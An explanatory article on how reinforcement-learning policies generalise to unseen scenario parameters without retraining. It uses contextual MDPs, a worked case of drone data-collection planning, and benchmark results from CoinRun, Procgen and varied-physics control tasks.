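# Generalising reinforcement-learning policies over varying scenario parameters without retraining

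## What it means for one policy to handle many scenarios

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually shifts its behaviour towards whatever collects more reward. Engineers have used the method to play video games, steer stratospheric balloons and control the plasma in a fusion reactor. The agent usually trains in one fixed environment, and its performance often drops when something changes, such as the weight of a load, the layout of a building or the time available. Retraining from scratch for every change is slow and expensive, so many researchers are looking for a single decision rule that works across a range of scenarios, including ones absent from its training.

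### One task in one scenario

A standard exercise is to balance a pole on a cart. The pole stands on a hinge, the cart runs along a track, and the agent can only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. In *Cart Pole*, the version in the widely used Gymnasium library of test environments, the **state** is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two pushes are the **actions**, and the agent receives a **reward** of +1 at each time step. Each attempt, called an **episode**, starts with all four numbers at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

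The **return** is the total reward over an episode, which here is the number of steps survived. Many algorithms multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. A **policy** is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A policy's **value function** gives the expected return from each state onward. For an expert policy, this is close to 500 when the pole is upright at the start, and close to 0 when the pole is already at 11 degrees and falling fast.

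Together, these pieces form a Markov decision process (MDP), written $(S, A, R, T, p)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $R$ is the reward function, $T$ is the transition function (the probability of each next state given the current state and action) and $p$ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the cart got there. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

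In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network with several layers represents the policy, the value function or both, and training adjusts the network's weights. *End-to-end* means that a single network maps sensor readings to actions and is trained as a whole. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) trained a seven-layer network of about 92,000 weights to turn camera images directly into motor torques for a robot, for tasks such as screwing a cap onto a bottle. The network was more consistent and generalised better than a system whose vision and control parts they had trained separately.

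A high return on one version of a task is weak evidence of skill at the task in general. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, trained an agent on the default settings of Pendulum, a simple balancing problem that deep reinforcement learning solved years ago. They then varied each setting on its own, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default. The agent's performance dropped a lot when they changed gravity or the pendulum's length, though some of the extreme settings may be impossible for any policy. It barely dropped when they changed the largest starting angle or starting speed. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, still counts failure outside the training distribution among the main limits on real-world use.

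### A family of scenarios

To reason about such changes one needs a description of many environments at once. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, supplied it. Their motivating case was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location and device, none of which changes during a visit. They called such fixed quantities the **context**. A **contextual MDP** is a set of contexts $C$ together with a function that assigns an MDP to each one:

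$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (S, A, R_c, T_c, p_c), \qquad c \in C.$$

The states and actions stay the same across the family. The rewards, the transitions and the starting distribution may depend on the context $c$, which stays fixed for the whole episode. One could instead treat the context as part of the state. Hallak and colleagues objected that this produces one large process made of disconnected pieces, since no action leads from one context to another, and that it hides what the pieces have in common. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the standard survey of the field, does include the context in the state, but requires it to stay fixed within an episode. It also lets the context affect what the agent observes.

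Scenario parameters can change different parts of the pole task. Gravity, the two masses, the length of the pole and the strength of the push alter the dynamics, so the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. A setting in Gymnasium changes the reward to 0 per step and −1 on failure, so a perfect episode scores 0 instead of 500. Another widens the range of starting states. Replacing the four numbers with a camera image, or moving the camera, alters only the observations. The time limit is also a parameter (an older version of the task stops at 200 steps). It hardly affects how to balance a pole, but in a delivery task it affects which detours are worth making.

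Researchers have studied some of these kinds of variation more than others. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state and 29 the observations, while only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. Their explanation is that rearranging or repainting objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

### Training scenarios, test scenarios and the gap between them

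Choose one set of contexts for training, $C_{\text{train}}$, and another for testing, $C_{\text{test}}$. Write $G(\pi, c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. Kirk and colleagues define **zero-shot policy transfer** as the problem of producing, from a fixed budget of interaction with the training contexts alone, a policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_{\text{test}}}\left[G(\pi, c)\right].$$

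The agent gets no training in the test contexts and no data from them beforehand. In Procgen, a suite of video games with randomly generated levels, the usual training set is 200 levels and the test set is every level the generator can make.

Papers do not all use "zero-shot" in the same way. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for a different problem, in which the dynamics stay the same and only the reward function is new. Results on that problem provide little evidence about whether a policy can handle changed dynamics, such as a heavier cart.

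Besides the test return itself, papers often report the **generalisation gap**:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_{\text{train}}}\left[G(\pi, c)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_{\text{test}}}\left[G(\pi, c)\right].$$

A small gap between training and test scores doesn't necessarily mean that a policy is good. A policy that averages 480 steps on the training poles and 400 on the test poles has a gap of 80. One that pushes left or right at random and drops every pole after about 20 steps, whatever its length, has a gap of about zero, despite being far worse. A large gap can also mislead. A flawless policy trained under a 500-step limit and tested under a 200-step limit has a gap of 300, even though its balancing has not become any worse.

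There is still a case for reporting the gap between training and test returns. Test problems in research are often quite unlike the eventual application, so an engineer might reasonably prefer an algorithm with a somewhat lower test return if its performance drops less between training and testing. Kirk and colleagues recommend the test return as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, for instance to separate algorithms that tie on test return. That seems right, provided that papers report the training and test returns along with the gap.

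It also matters where the test contexts lie. If training covers pole lengths from 0.25 to 0.75, a test at 0.6 is **interpolation** and a test at 1.0 is **extrapolation**. In *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023), Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues made this distinction with a toy equation whose single coefficient was the context. They trained on −5, −1, 1 and 5, tested from −10 to 10, and counted everything beyond ±5 as extrapolation. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) also scores interpolation and extrapolation on separate sets of contexts.

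Two or more parameters allow an intermediate case. If training varies either the pole's length or the cart's mass while keeping the other at its standard value, a moderately long pole on a moderately heavy cart is a new combination of familiar values. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. An average over all the test contexts can hide the fact that a policy does well on one of these kinds of test and badly on another.

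### Observed and hidden parameters

A context is **observed** if the policy receives it as an input, and **hidden** otherwise. If a policy receives the cart's four numbers but not the pole's length, the context is hidden.

When some of the state is hidden from the policy, the problem becomes a **partially observable** MDP, or POMDP. A POMDP adds a set of possible observations and a function $\phi$ that produces an observation from the true state, and the policy receives only the observation. A contextual MDP with a hidden context is a POMDP, because two situations with identical observations may require different actions. The problem can remain partially observable even when the policy is given the context. For example, a single camera frame shows the angle of the pole but not how fast it is falling.

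Biedenkapp gives a very small example of the harm this can do. The context is 0 or 1, the action is 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. A policy without access to the context must treat both cases alike, so if the contexts are equally likely, it averages 0.5 whether it always picks the same action or chooses at random. A policy with the context as input scores 1 every time. A policy that isn't given the context but has memory and receives the reward as input can identify the context after one try and choose correctly from then on.

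Benjamins and colleagues show that one context-blind policy can be optimal in two scenarios only if no state reachable in both requires different actions. How far real tasks break this condition has to be measured, and the evidence on the pole task is mixed. Benjamins and colleagues trained one agent on 64 pole lengths without revealing the length (a **generalist**) and a separate agent for each length (the **specialists**). The generalist's typical return was at least 30 points lower than the specialists', and it completed around 40% fewer episodes. A policy's **regret** is how far its return falls below the best achievable in a scenario, which was estimated here by the specialists' return. Yet Beukman and colleagues point to earlier work in which ordinary context-blind agents generalised well on the same task. The missing information may also not account for all of the 30 points, since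 fitting one network to 64 versions of a problem is harder than fitting it to one.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that training on a limited number of scenarios makes even a fully observed task partially observable in effect, because the agent can have complete sensor readings and still not be sure how an unfamiliar scenario behaves.

### What each option needs in a new scenario

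An engineer has several options for handling a scenario outside the training set. The most useful way to distinguish them is by what each requires once the new scenario appears.

| Option | Needed in the new scenario | Do the weights change there? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A full training run | Yes, from scratch |
| Fine-tuning, or gradient-based meta-learning | Some episodes and some updates | Yes, from an existing policy |
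| In-episode adaptation | Only the experience of the episode under way | No |
| Fixed reactive policy | Nothing beyond the current observation | No |

Retraining from scratch makes the fewest assumptions but needs the most interaction with each new scenario. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) note that a standard algorithm may take hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn even a toy problem such as walking to an unknown point on a circle. **Fine-tuning** takes a policy that works in another scenario and continues training it in the new one. **Meta-learning** trains over many tasks so that the next one is quick to learn. The best-known gradient-based method, from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), searches for initial weights that need only a few updates for a new task. Each update still requires fresh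 attempts in the new scenario, and the preparatory training takes much more data than ordinary training, so meta-learning makes sense when new scenarios arrive often.

**In-episode adaptation** changes a policy's behaviour without changing its weights. The policy has a memory, commonly a recurrent network, and responds differently as observations accumulate. Kirk and colleagues count this as zero-shot if it happens within the single scored episode. Some memory-based meta-learning methods adapt over several episodes, so whether the same network qualifies depends on whether it gets practice episodes before the scored one. A reactive policy has no memory, so it must already have an acceptable response to every observation.

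Safety and auditing are two reasons to accept the restrictions in the last two rows. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cooking in a stranger's kitchen, where the random behaviour of early training would be dangerous. Even a policy that will keep learning therefore has to behave acceptably when it is first deployed. Kirk and colleagues add that in high-stakes uses somebody may have to verify or audit the policy, and would have to do so again after every update.

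### Why every method needs assumptions

No method can generalise over every contextual MDP. Suppose a policy balances the pole perfectly, and then somebody crosses the wires so that the command for "left" pushes right. The initial readings don't reveal the change. A reactive policy that succeeds with one wiring will push the wrong way every time with the other. Memory helps only if the agent survives long enough to notice the change, and one can always imagine a scenario in which the first wrong push ends the episode. Kirk and colleagues offer no formal proof, but they compare this limit to the "no free lunch" theorems, under which better performance on some problems means worse performance on others.

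One might hope that similarity between scenarios is enough. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that in the worst case it isn't. Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, with total reward at most 1. They construct families of scenarios with identical transitions and with rewards that differ by only about $1/H$ per step. Each scenario is easy to solve separately, and a single policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. Finding a policy that does well on average can nevertheless take on the order of

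$$\min\left\{|A|^H,\ 2^d\right\}$$

queries to the simulator, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions and 50 steps the first term is already about $10^{15}$. The construction is a branching tree of possible action sequences, in which the small differences in reward are just large enough to hide the one path that works everywhere.

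Two other results in the same paper cover easier cases. If rewards and transition probabilities differ by much less than $1/H$, any policy earns nearly the same return in every scenario, so a policy that is near-optimal in one is near-optimal in all. If one policy is near-optimal from *every* state, not just from the start, an efficient algorithm exists. However, the proof covers only scenarios that share the same deterministic transitions, which Malik and colleagues call a toy setting. A worst-case tree is also a poor model of balancing a pole on a cart, where a slightly longer pole presumably calls for slightly different pushes, though this assumption about how scenarios resemble one another can fail.

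Every practical method makes some such assumption, often without stating it. Domain randomisation, which draws new parameters at random for each training episode, assumes that the training range comes close enough to whatever the policy will meet. Adapting within an episode works only if early observations reveal the scenario while mistakes are still tolerable, and fine-tuning assumes that the old weights are a better starting point than random ones. *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes shared structure between training and test contexts as usual in this research, so most published scores were obtained under that condition.

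## A worked case: one drone policy for changing data-collection missions

Engineers embed wireless sensors in bridges and other large structures, and a drone can fly past to collect the readings. Planning the flight is difficult because the battery is small and buildings block both the drone and the radio signal. Most earlier planners solved one mission at a time. If the number of sensors, their positions or the flying time changed, an optimiser had to compute a new route and a learned policy had to train again. Bayerlein, Theile and colleagues (2020), in *UAV Path Planning for Wireless Data Harvesting*, instead trained one policy for a whole range of missions. (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle, the technical term for a drone.)

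### The mission as a decision problem

The simulated city is a grid of 16 × 16 cells, each 10 metres wide. The drone flies at a height of 10 metres, between the buildings, and moves at most one cell per time step. It must stay out of buildings and no-fly zones and land in a marked zone before its flying time runs out. The state consists of the drone's position, its remaining flying time, a map of the city, the sensors' coordinates, how much data each sensor had at the start, and how much it has sent. The six actions are north, east, south, west, hover and land.

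Each time step has four communication slots. In each slot, the sensor with the strongest signal, among those with data left, transmits; the policy doesn't choose it. The sensor sends at a rate of $\log_2(1 + \text{SNR})$, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. Doubling the distance to a sensor weakens its signal about 5-fold if the line of sight is clear and about 12-fold if a building is in the way. The policy receives no map of signal strength, so it has to learn from experience where reception is good.

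The reward has four terms. The drone receives a positive reward for the data it collects in each step. It receives a penalty whenever a safety controller has to stop it from entering a building or no-fly zone, a constant penalty for every step before the mission is complete, and a further penalty if time runs out before it has landed.

To learn the policy, Bayerlein and colleagues used a **double deep Q-network**. The quantity $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. A neural network with weights $\theta$ takes in the state and puts out six Q-values, one per action. After training, the drone always takes the action with the highest value. During training it chooses at random, with higher-valued actions more likely, so that it keeps exploring. A memory stores each step as a state, an action, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$,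 and training moves $Q_\theta(s,a)$ towards the target

$$Y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\theta}\!\left(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a')\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar\theta$ are the weights of a second network, a lagging copy of the first. The first network picks the next action and the second one scores it. A single network doing both jobs tends to overestimate. If six actions are all worth 10 and the estimates scatter around 10, the highest estimate will usually be above 10, and the network would then learn from that inflated number.

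Each training mission begins with a new random draw of the scenario parameters, an instance of domain randomisation. In the main test city, which the authors call Manhattan, a mission has two to five sensors with 5 to 20 units of data each, 35 to 70 steps of flying time and one of eight possible starting positions. The time limits and starting positions alone give 36 × 8 = 288 combinations, and the sensors can stand on any free cell, so the same mission will hardly ever occur twice. The policy observes all of these parameters.

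### Drawing the mission as a map centred on the drone

An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs, but the obvious way to describe a mission, listing two coordinates and a data volume for each sensor, takes six numbers for two sensors and fifteen for five. The order of the list is also arbitrary, so swapping two sensors produces a different input for the same mission.

Bayerlein and colleagues instead represented the mission as a stack of map layers, like the colour channels of an image. Three layers mark the landing zones, no-fly zones and buildings. Two more give the amount of data available and the amount already collected in each cell that contains a sensor. An extra sensor adds a non-zero cell but leaves the input the same size. The remaining flying time enters separately as a single number.

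A convolutional network processes these layers by sliding small filters across the map, so it can detect a pattern, such as a sensor beside a wall, wherever the pattern occurs. The network then flattens the result into a long list in which each entry belongs to one location on the map. The network's next layer has separate weights for each entry, so what those weights learn depends on whether "location" means a fixed place in the city or a place relative to the drone.

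Take a city of 3 × 3 cells, with north at the top. In mission A the drone is over the bottom-left cell, and a sensor with 8 units of data stands in the middle cell. In mission B both are one cell further east. The data layers are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&8&0\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&0&8\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In both missions the sensor is one cell north and one cell east of the drone, so unless something is in the way, the same move is sensible. However, the 8 is in a different cell each time, and the network has to learn the right response to each combination of drone position and sensor position. Centring shifts the map until the drone is in the middle. A drone in one corner still needs a map that reaches the opposite corner, two cells away in each direction, so the map has to grow to 5 × 5. Both missions now produce the same data layer:

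$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&8&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The other layers still differ because the drone in mission A is closer to the western edge of the city. A centred map of an $M \times M$ city needs $(2M-1) \times (2M-1)$ cells, which is 31 × 31 for the Manhattan map.

An experiment compared three training runs using centred maps with three using uncentred ones to test whether centring helps. The uncentred maps were padded to the same size and had an extra layer marking the drone's position, so both kinds of agent had the same information. The agents with centred maps earned clearly more reward and collected clearly more data throughout training.

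### Results on 1,000 random missions

Bayerlein and colleagues then tested the trained agent on 1,000 random missions. On the Manhattan map, the agent landed in time in 99.5% of missions and collected 94.8% of the data. A second agent, trained on a map that is part open field and part city, always with two sensors, landed in 99.9% of missions and collected 90.0% of the data.

In individual flights, the policy responded to the parameters. In one mission with a limit of 35 steps, too few to collect everything, the drone ignored an isolated sensor and landed early, having collected all the data within reach. On the half-open map, it stayed in an awkward courtyard only as long as it needed to collect the data there.

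The missing 5.2% on the Manhattan map is hard to interpret. Some missions contain more data than any drone could collect in the time available, and the authors did not calculate the best possible result for each mission, so the policy's regret is unknown. The test missions came from the same parameter ranges as the training missions, so they test interpolation.

### Several drones and larger cities

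*Multi-UAV Path Planning for Wireless Data Harvesting with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bayerlein, Theile and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to teams of one to three drones. Every drone runs a copy of the same network. Extra map layers show where the other drones are, their flying times and whether they are still active, so the number of drones can vary in the same way as the number of sensors.

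Centring takes a lot of computation in a larger city, where a 50 × 50 grid becomes 99 × 99, or 9,801 cells per layer. The drone policy therefore uses a scheme from *UAV Path Planning using Global and Local Map Information* (2020), which replaces the large map with two small ones. The local map keeps the 17 × 17 cells around the drone in full detail. The global map covers everything but averages each block of 5 × 5 cells into one, which leaves 19 × 19. Together they have 650 cells per layer, and the network needs about 1 million weights instead of 34 million. The averaging merges two distant sensors in the same block into one number, but distant sensors mostly affect the general direction of flight. The local map preserves the detail of nearby walls, which affect the next move.

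| | One drone, Manhattan | Team, Manhattan32 | Team, Urban50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 50 × 50 |
| Drones | 1 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Sensors | 2–5 | 3–10 | 5–10 |
| Flying time (steps) | 35–70 | 50–150 | 100–200 |
| Starting positions | 8 | 18 | 40 |
| All drones landed in time | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Data collected, counting only missions with safe landings | 94.6% | 87.5% | 81.1% |

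The missions also became harder, so the falling scores don't show that the method gets worse with size. An operator can use a policy that covers the whole range to compare options before buying equipment. On Manhattan32, for example, one drone with 150 steps collected about as much as two drones with 75 steps each, around 88% on average.

The authors also trained agents on plain lists of numbers, with enough slots for the largest number of drones and sensors. None of these agents coped with the changing missions, whether they used absolute or relative positions and small or large networks. This is weaker evidence for using maps than it looks, because the lists left out the buildings, no-fly zones and landing zones, which those agents had to discover by trial and error. The authors acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair.

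Finally, Bayerlein and colleagues moved one parameter at a time beyond its training range and ran 500 missions for each value. With more sensors or more data per sensor, performance followed the same trend as inside the range. Adding a fourth drone reduced the score slightly, mainly because a larger team is more likely to have a drone miss its landing. They call this successful extrapolation, which seems fair for modest changes to a single parameter. The tests provide little evidence of how the policy would perform with several parameters outside their ranges at once.

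### From new missions to new cities

Each of these agents trained and flew in a single city, so the street layout stayed the same while the sensors, time limits and teams varied. A network could therefore memorise where the walls are and which corners block the signal, and none of the tests would reveal it.

The paper also does not compare its generalists with specialists trained for one mission. It notes that finding the best solution to a single mission would require different exploration settings and reward weights, so a fair comparison would take extra work. Without one, we cannot tell how much less data a generalist collects in exchange for its flexibility.

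Later work from the same group tested agents in new cities, though on a related task called coverage, in which a drone must view every cell of a target area with its camera. *Learning to Recharge* (Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2023) again used global and local maps, and let the drone stop to recharge. An agent trained on ten maps solved 99.3% of missions on an easy unseen map and 35.0% on a harder one, where a long barrier divides the area. Agents trained on only one other map solved between 25% and 95% of missions on the easy map and fewer than 10% on the hard one, although single-map agents flew shorter routes on the maps they were trained on.

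Theile and colleagues also made a small change to a familiar map, adding a second entrance to a castle-shaped obstacle. The agent trained only on the original map kept using the old entrance, even when the new one was quicker. An agent trained on three maps never took the new entrance, but the ten-map agent sometimes did.

Rotating a map gives an even simpler test, because the old route still works once it is turned by the same angle. In *Equivariant Ensembles and Regularization for Reinforcement Learning in Map-based Path Planning* (2024), Theile, Cao and colleagues found that a standard agent solved every mission on its ten training maps but only 58% when the same maps were rotated. To fix this, they fed the network all four rotations of the map, turned the resulting action probabilities back, and averaged them. The agent then solved every mission on the rotated maps. On ten unseen maps,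 the method raised the average share of the target area covered from 71% to 86%. They suggested that further progress would need many more maps, probably from an automatic generator.

*Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Theile, Zapata Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) did use such a generator. Training success on full-size maps rose above 80%, and because the generator kept producing new maps, that figure is close to a test result on unseen maps. The agent also completed missions on two hand-designed maps, but the paper shows only example flights for these and gives no success rate. The aircraft and the network changed too, so the improvement can't be credited to the variety of maps alone.

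### Reading objects as a set or a graph

The 2025 coverage agent received no-fly zones and target areas as sets of rectangles instead of the earlier grid maps. It processed the rectangles with **attention**, a method that can handle a varying number of objects.

Toure, Tsilimantos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Energy and Data Collection in UAV-aided IoT Networks*, applied attention to the original data-collection task. Each sensor becomes a vector containing its relative position, remaining data and signal strength. The network turns every vector into a query, a key and a value, and stacks these as the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. It then computes

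$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns the match between each query and each key into positive weights that sum to one, so every object receives a weighted average of the values. The same formula works for three rows or ten, and reordering the sensors merely reorders the output. A last step takes the maximum of each feature across the sensors, which gives a summary of fixed length. In practice the program still sets a maximum, here 12 sensors, and masks the empty slots.

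The agent trained with six sensors and was tested with three to ten. With ten sensors and a larger battery than in training, it collected about 80% of the data, while the best agent with global and local maps collected 72%. It also had fewer weights (91,781 versus 165,829). Attention may not explain the whole difference, because the sensor vectors included the current signal strength and the maps did not.

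A **graph network** represents objects as nodes and the relations between them as links. Every node uses the same weights to combine information from its neighbours, so the network can run on graphs of different sizes. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Queue-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for UAV-ISAC-Assisted Maritime Data Collection*, used one to send drones to drifting buoys. Their policy also has to decide which drones serve which buoys, so the number of possible decisions grows with the input. It builds the assignment one link at a time and excludes any link that would exceed a drone's or buoy's capacity. Without retraining, the policy outperformed competing methods when the network of drones and buoys doubled in size and when missions became five times longer. However, all the methods could have performed worse at the larger size, so this result doesn't establish that the policy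 performs as well there as at the size it trained on.

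## What tests on unseen scenarios have found

Drone agents trained on ten maps did better on new maps than agents trained on one, but ten maps were too few for the harder test. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a video game that can generate billions of levels, to find out how many training scenarios an agent needs (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The most common benchmarks at the time used the same levels for training and testing, so an agent could score well by memorising them.

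### How many levels CoinRun agents needed

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie in between, and hitting one ends the episode. The only reward comes from reaching the coin. A program builds each level from a number called a **seed**, which determines the level's length, height and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same level.

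Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Another agent received a random level in every episode and met about 2 million levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps and then, with its weights fixed, played 10,000 episodes on unseen levels. The experiment used both a small network, with three convolutional layers, and a deeper one, with five training runs for each set of levels. The table gives the percentage of levels completed.

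| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 76 | 98 | 91 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 8,000 | 89 | 84 | 98 | 97 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

With 100 training levels, both networks completed nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of the unseen ones. They had **overfitted**, meaning they had learned details of the training levels that did not help on others. Cobbe and colleagues describe the small network's overfitting as substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. With 4,000 levels, the deeper network had a gap of only about 2 percentage points between training and unseen levels, so the number of levels needed depends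 partly on the network.

The effect of adding training levels also depends on the task. In a maze game where the agent saw only the cells around it, the gap between performance on training mazes and unseen mazes was still 12 points with 16,000 training mazes and closed only at about 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun, with several coins scattered across platforms, the average score on unseen levels rose from 2.2 with 100 training levels to 15.9 with unlimited levels. The score on the training levels first fell from 14.0 to 10.4, then rose to 16.0.

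The rise in training performance with more levels is unusual. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, a larger training set usually lowers performance on that set because there is more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels works as a curriculum, in which skills learned on easy levels help with hard ones. They also found that standard regularisation methods, such as a penalty on large weights, narrowed the gap between training and test performance at 500 training levels.

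### Procgen's sixteen games

Results from one game may not apply to others, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) released Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Each game has its own level generator, which varies the layout, the artwork and where and when objects appear. Every game provides a 64 × 64 pixel colour image and accepts the same 15 actions, so a researcher can use one training program for all of them, but trains a separate agent for each game.

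Procgen has two recommended tests of generalisation. In the hard setting an agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps, and in the easy setting on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The test in both cases draws from the full range of levels at that difficulty. Because the games use different point scales, the paper converts each return $R$ to a normalised return,

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

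where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are fixed constants for each game, chosen so that nearly all scores fall between 0 and 1.

The baseline agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. They overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen ones. In a few games the gap was small only because the agents did badly on the training levels too.

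Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Each episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved on to the next whenever it succeeded. This resembles the older standard benchmark of Atari games, where an agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations. The agents became competent on the first several levels in most games. Their scores collapsed when the researchers shuffled the levels, and the paper concludes that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

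In a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, entrants submitted training code, which the organisers ran on the 16 public games and on four that the entrants had never seen. Training lasted 8 million steps. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) report in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* that the winning team reached a normalised return of 0.61 with 200 training levels and 0.77 with unlimited levels, compared with 0.20 and 0.37 for the organisers' PPO baseline.

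With 200 training levels, the winner scored three times as high as the baseline, but the limited number of levels lowered both scores by about the same amount, 0.16 or 0.17. The final scores are somewhat inflated because each was the best of three trials.

### Varying the physics directly

A Procgen seed changes many things about a level at once. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues instead varied two or three physical quantities in each of six control tasks. In two tasks, a simulated robot has to walk, either on two legs (HalfCheetah) or on one (Hopper). The other four are to balance a pole on a cart, hold a pendulum upright, swing up a two-part pendulum and push a car up a hill.

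Each task came in three versions. The fixed version (D) kept every parameter at its default. The random version (R) drew new parameter values for each episode from a range around the default, and the extreme version (E) drew them from just outside that range. For the pendulum, length and mass were both 1 in the fixed version and between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version. In the extreme version, each was between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5.

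The score was the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached a set goal, such as walking 20 metres. This is easier to compare across scenarios than the return, because a robot with a heavier body uses more energy and so earns less reward, even if it walks just as far.

Packer and colleagues reported three numbers for each algorithm. *Default* is the success rate after training and testing on the fixed version, and *interpolation* is the rate after training and testing on the random version. *Extrapolation* combines three success rates:

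$$\text{Extrapolation} = \sqrt[3]{s_{DR} \times s_{DE} \times s_{RE}},$$

where the first letter is the training version and the second is the test version. This is a geometric mean, which falls sharply if any one rate is low. Rates of 90%, 90% and 10% give 43%, whereas their ordinary average is 63%. Two of the three rates come from agents that trained in a single scenario, so the score is not a clean measure of how far randomised training carries beyond its own range.

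The table shows average success rates, in percent, over the six tasks. PPO and A2C are general-purpose algorithms. EPOpt concentrates training on the scenarios where the policy does worst, and RL² trains a recurrent network to adjust to a scenario as it acts.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
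| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Policies trained plainly on varied scenarios interpolated fairly well. PPO's success rate over the whole random range was less than 8 percentage points below its rate in a single fixed scenario, and A2C's was less than 2 points below. Extrapolation was clearly worse.

The specialised methods' performance depended heavily on the algorithm they were combined with. EPOpt improved PPO's average scores, but with A2C it usually failed to learn even the fixed tasks. RL² was hard to train with either algorithm, although Packer and colleagues gave it an advantage by scoring only the second of two episodes in each scenario. It did very well on one task, the pendulum, where, with A2C, it scored nearly 100% on interpolation and 82% on extrapolation.

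The averages also conceal large differences between tasks. These are PPO's results on four of the six.

| Task | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Car on a hill | 100 | 84 | 90 |
| Hopper | 86 | 40 | 10 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 32 | 0 |

PPO scored zero for extrapolation on the pendulum because it never learned the task, failing even in the fixed scenario. Most of EPOpt's apparent advantage in extrapolation comes from this task. Excluding it raises PPO's average from 48% to 58%, but raises the average for EPOpt with PPO only from 59% to 60%. EPOpt's advantage in interpolation is better supported, because it raised the success rate on Hopper from PPO's 40% to 81%.

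Scenarios far from the training range aren't necessarily difficult. In tests by Packer and colleagues, a car that had to climb a hill did better outside the training range than inside it. Many of the extreme scenarios were easy because a strong push gets the car up the hill quickly.

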